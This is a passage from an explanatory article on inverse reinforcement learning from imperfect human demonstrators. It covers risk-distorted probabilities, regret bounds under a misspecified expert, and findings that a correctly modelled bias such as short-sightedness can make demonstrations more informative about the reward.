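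Some errors are regular enough to model directly. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people judge probabilities correctly. Suppose a path beside lava has a 5% chance of a slip, but the person acts as if the chance were 20%. A learner that assumes the person is acting on the 5% figure will infer that the person thinks lava is about four times as bad as they do.

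One approach models a person's attitude to risk as a set of distorted probabilities, called a risk envelope. The learner randomly samples disturbances for the expert to respond to, favouring those likely to reveal an unseen part of the envelope's boundary. In experiments, this made learning faster and less variable than without active selection. The method handles distorted judgements of risk, but it wouldn't help with someone who misreads the controls.

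### An error that more demonstrations don't remove

Villin and colleagues also extended their guarantee for choosing environments to experts who don't fit the model. They suppose that the expert behaves as if pursuing a slightly wrong reward, the same one in every environment. Up to constant factors, the learner's regret is then at most

$$\text{the usual bound} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$$

where ε_mis is the expert's own regret in the environment where the expert does worst. The usual bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but ε_mis doesn't. The learner ends up roughly as good as the person who taught it.

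A wrong value of β is a special case, since it has the same effect as multiplying every reward by a constant. The bound on the added error grows with the square of the mismatch. If the person's β is 50% lower than the learner assumes, the bound is 25 times as large as when it is 10% lower.

This result is reassuring, but the proof covers only very small errors. With the settings Villin and colleagues used in their experiments, the wrong reward must lie within about 0.000005 of the true one, on a scale where the weights can have a total length of 1. For a reward of that length, β could be off by only about 0.0005%. The condition comes from a worst-case argument, and larger errors may well be harmless in practice. The main experiments don't show whether they are, because the expert followed the assumed model exactly.

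The condition also excludes people whose errors depend on the situation. If someone misjudges only icy roads or crowded tables, there may be no single reward that explains their behavior in all environments.

### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A learner that knows how a person errs can sometimes learn more from that person than from a faultless expert. At the fork, a faultless expert with ordinary foresight goes round the mud whether the penalty is 3 or 5, because both are above the threshold of 1.98. For the short-sighted person with a discount factor of 0.5, the threshold is 3.93. That person walks through the mud if the penalty is 3 and goes round it if the penalty is 5, so the learner can distinguish the two penalties from one choice.

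In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people in small random decision problems with eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including random errors, short-sightedness and over-optimism. Given enough data and a correct model of the person, seven of the eight made behaviour more informative about the reward, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. The exception was a model of loss aversion.

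The same effect appeared in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, which leaves 2 bits to learn. Drivers who planned three steps ahead gave about 1 bit of information, and those who planned five steps ahead gave 0.8. Those who planned seven steps ahead gave almost none, because they merged between the same two cars whatever their reward was. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

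The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the results could be worse than if the learner had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. This can happen at the fork. Suppose the penalty is either 1 or 3, with β = 2. If it is 3, the short-sighted person still walks through the mud 86% of the time. A learner that assumes ordinary foresight counts each walk through the mud as about 8 to 1 evidence for a penalty of 1. A learner that knows about the short-sightedness counts it as only 1.15 to 1, and counts a single trip round the mud as 47 to 1 evidence for a penalty of 3.

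The learner's model of the demonstrator's bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many of the tests by Chan and colleagues, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. Discovering the kind of bias from behaviour is harder. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations in 2019 and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

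Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly on purpose, so that their choices reveal more about the reward. They didn't try this with real people. If a demonstrator followed the instructions only some of the time, the learner would again have the wrong model of the demonstrator.
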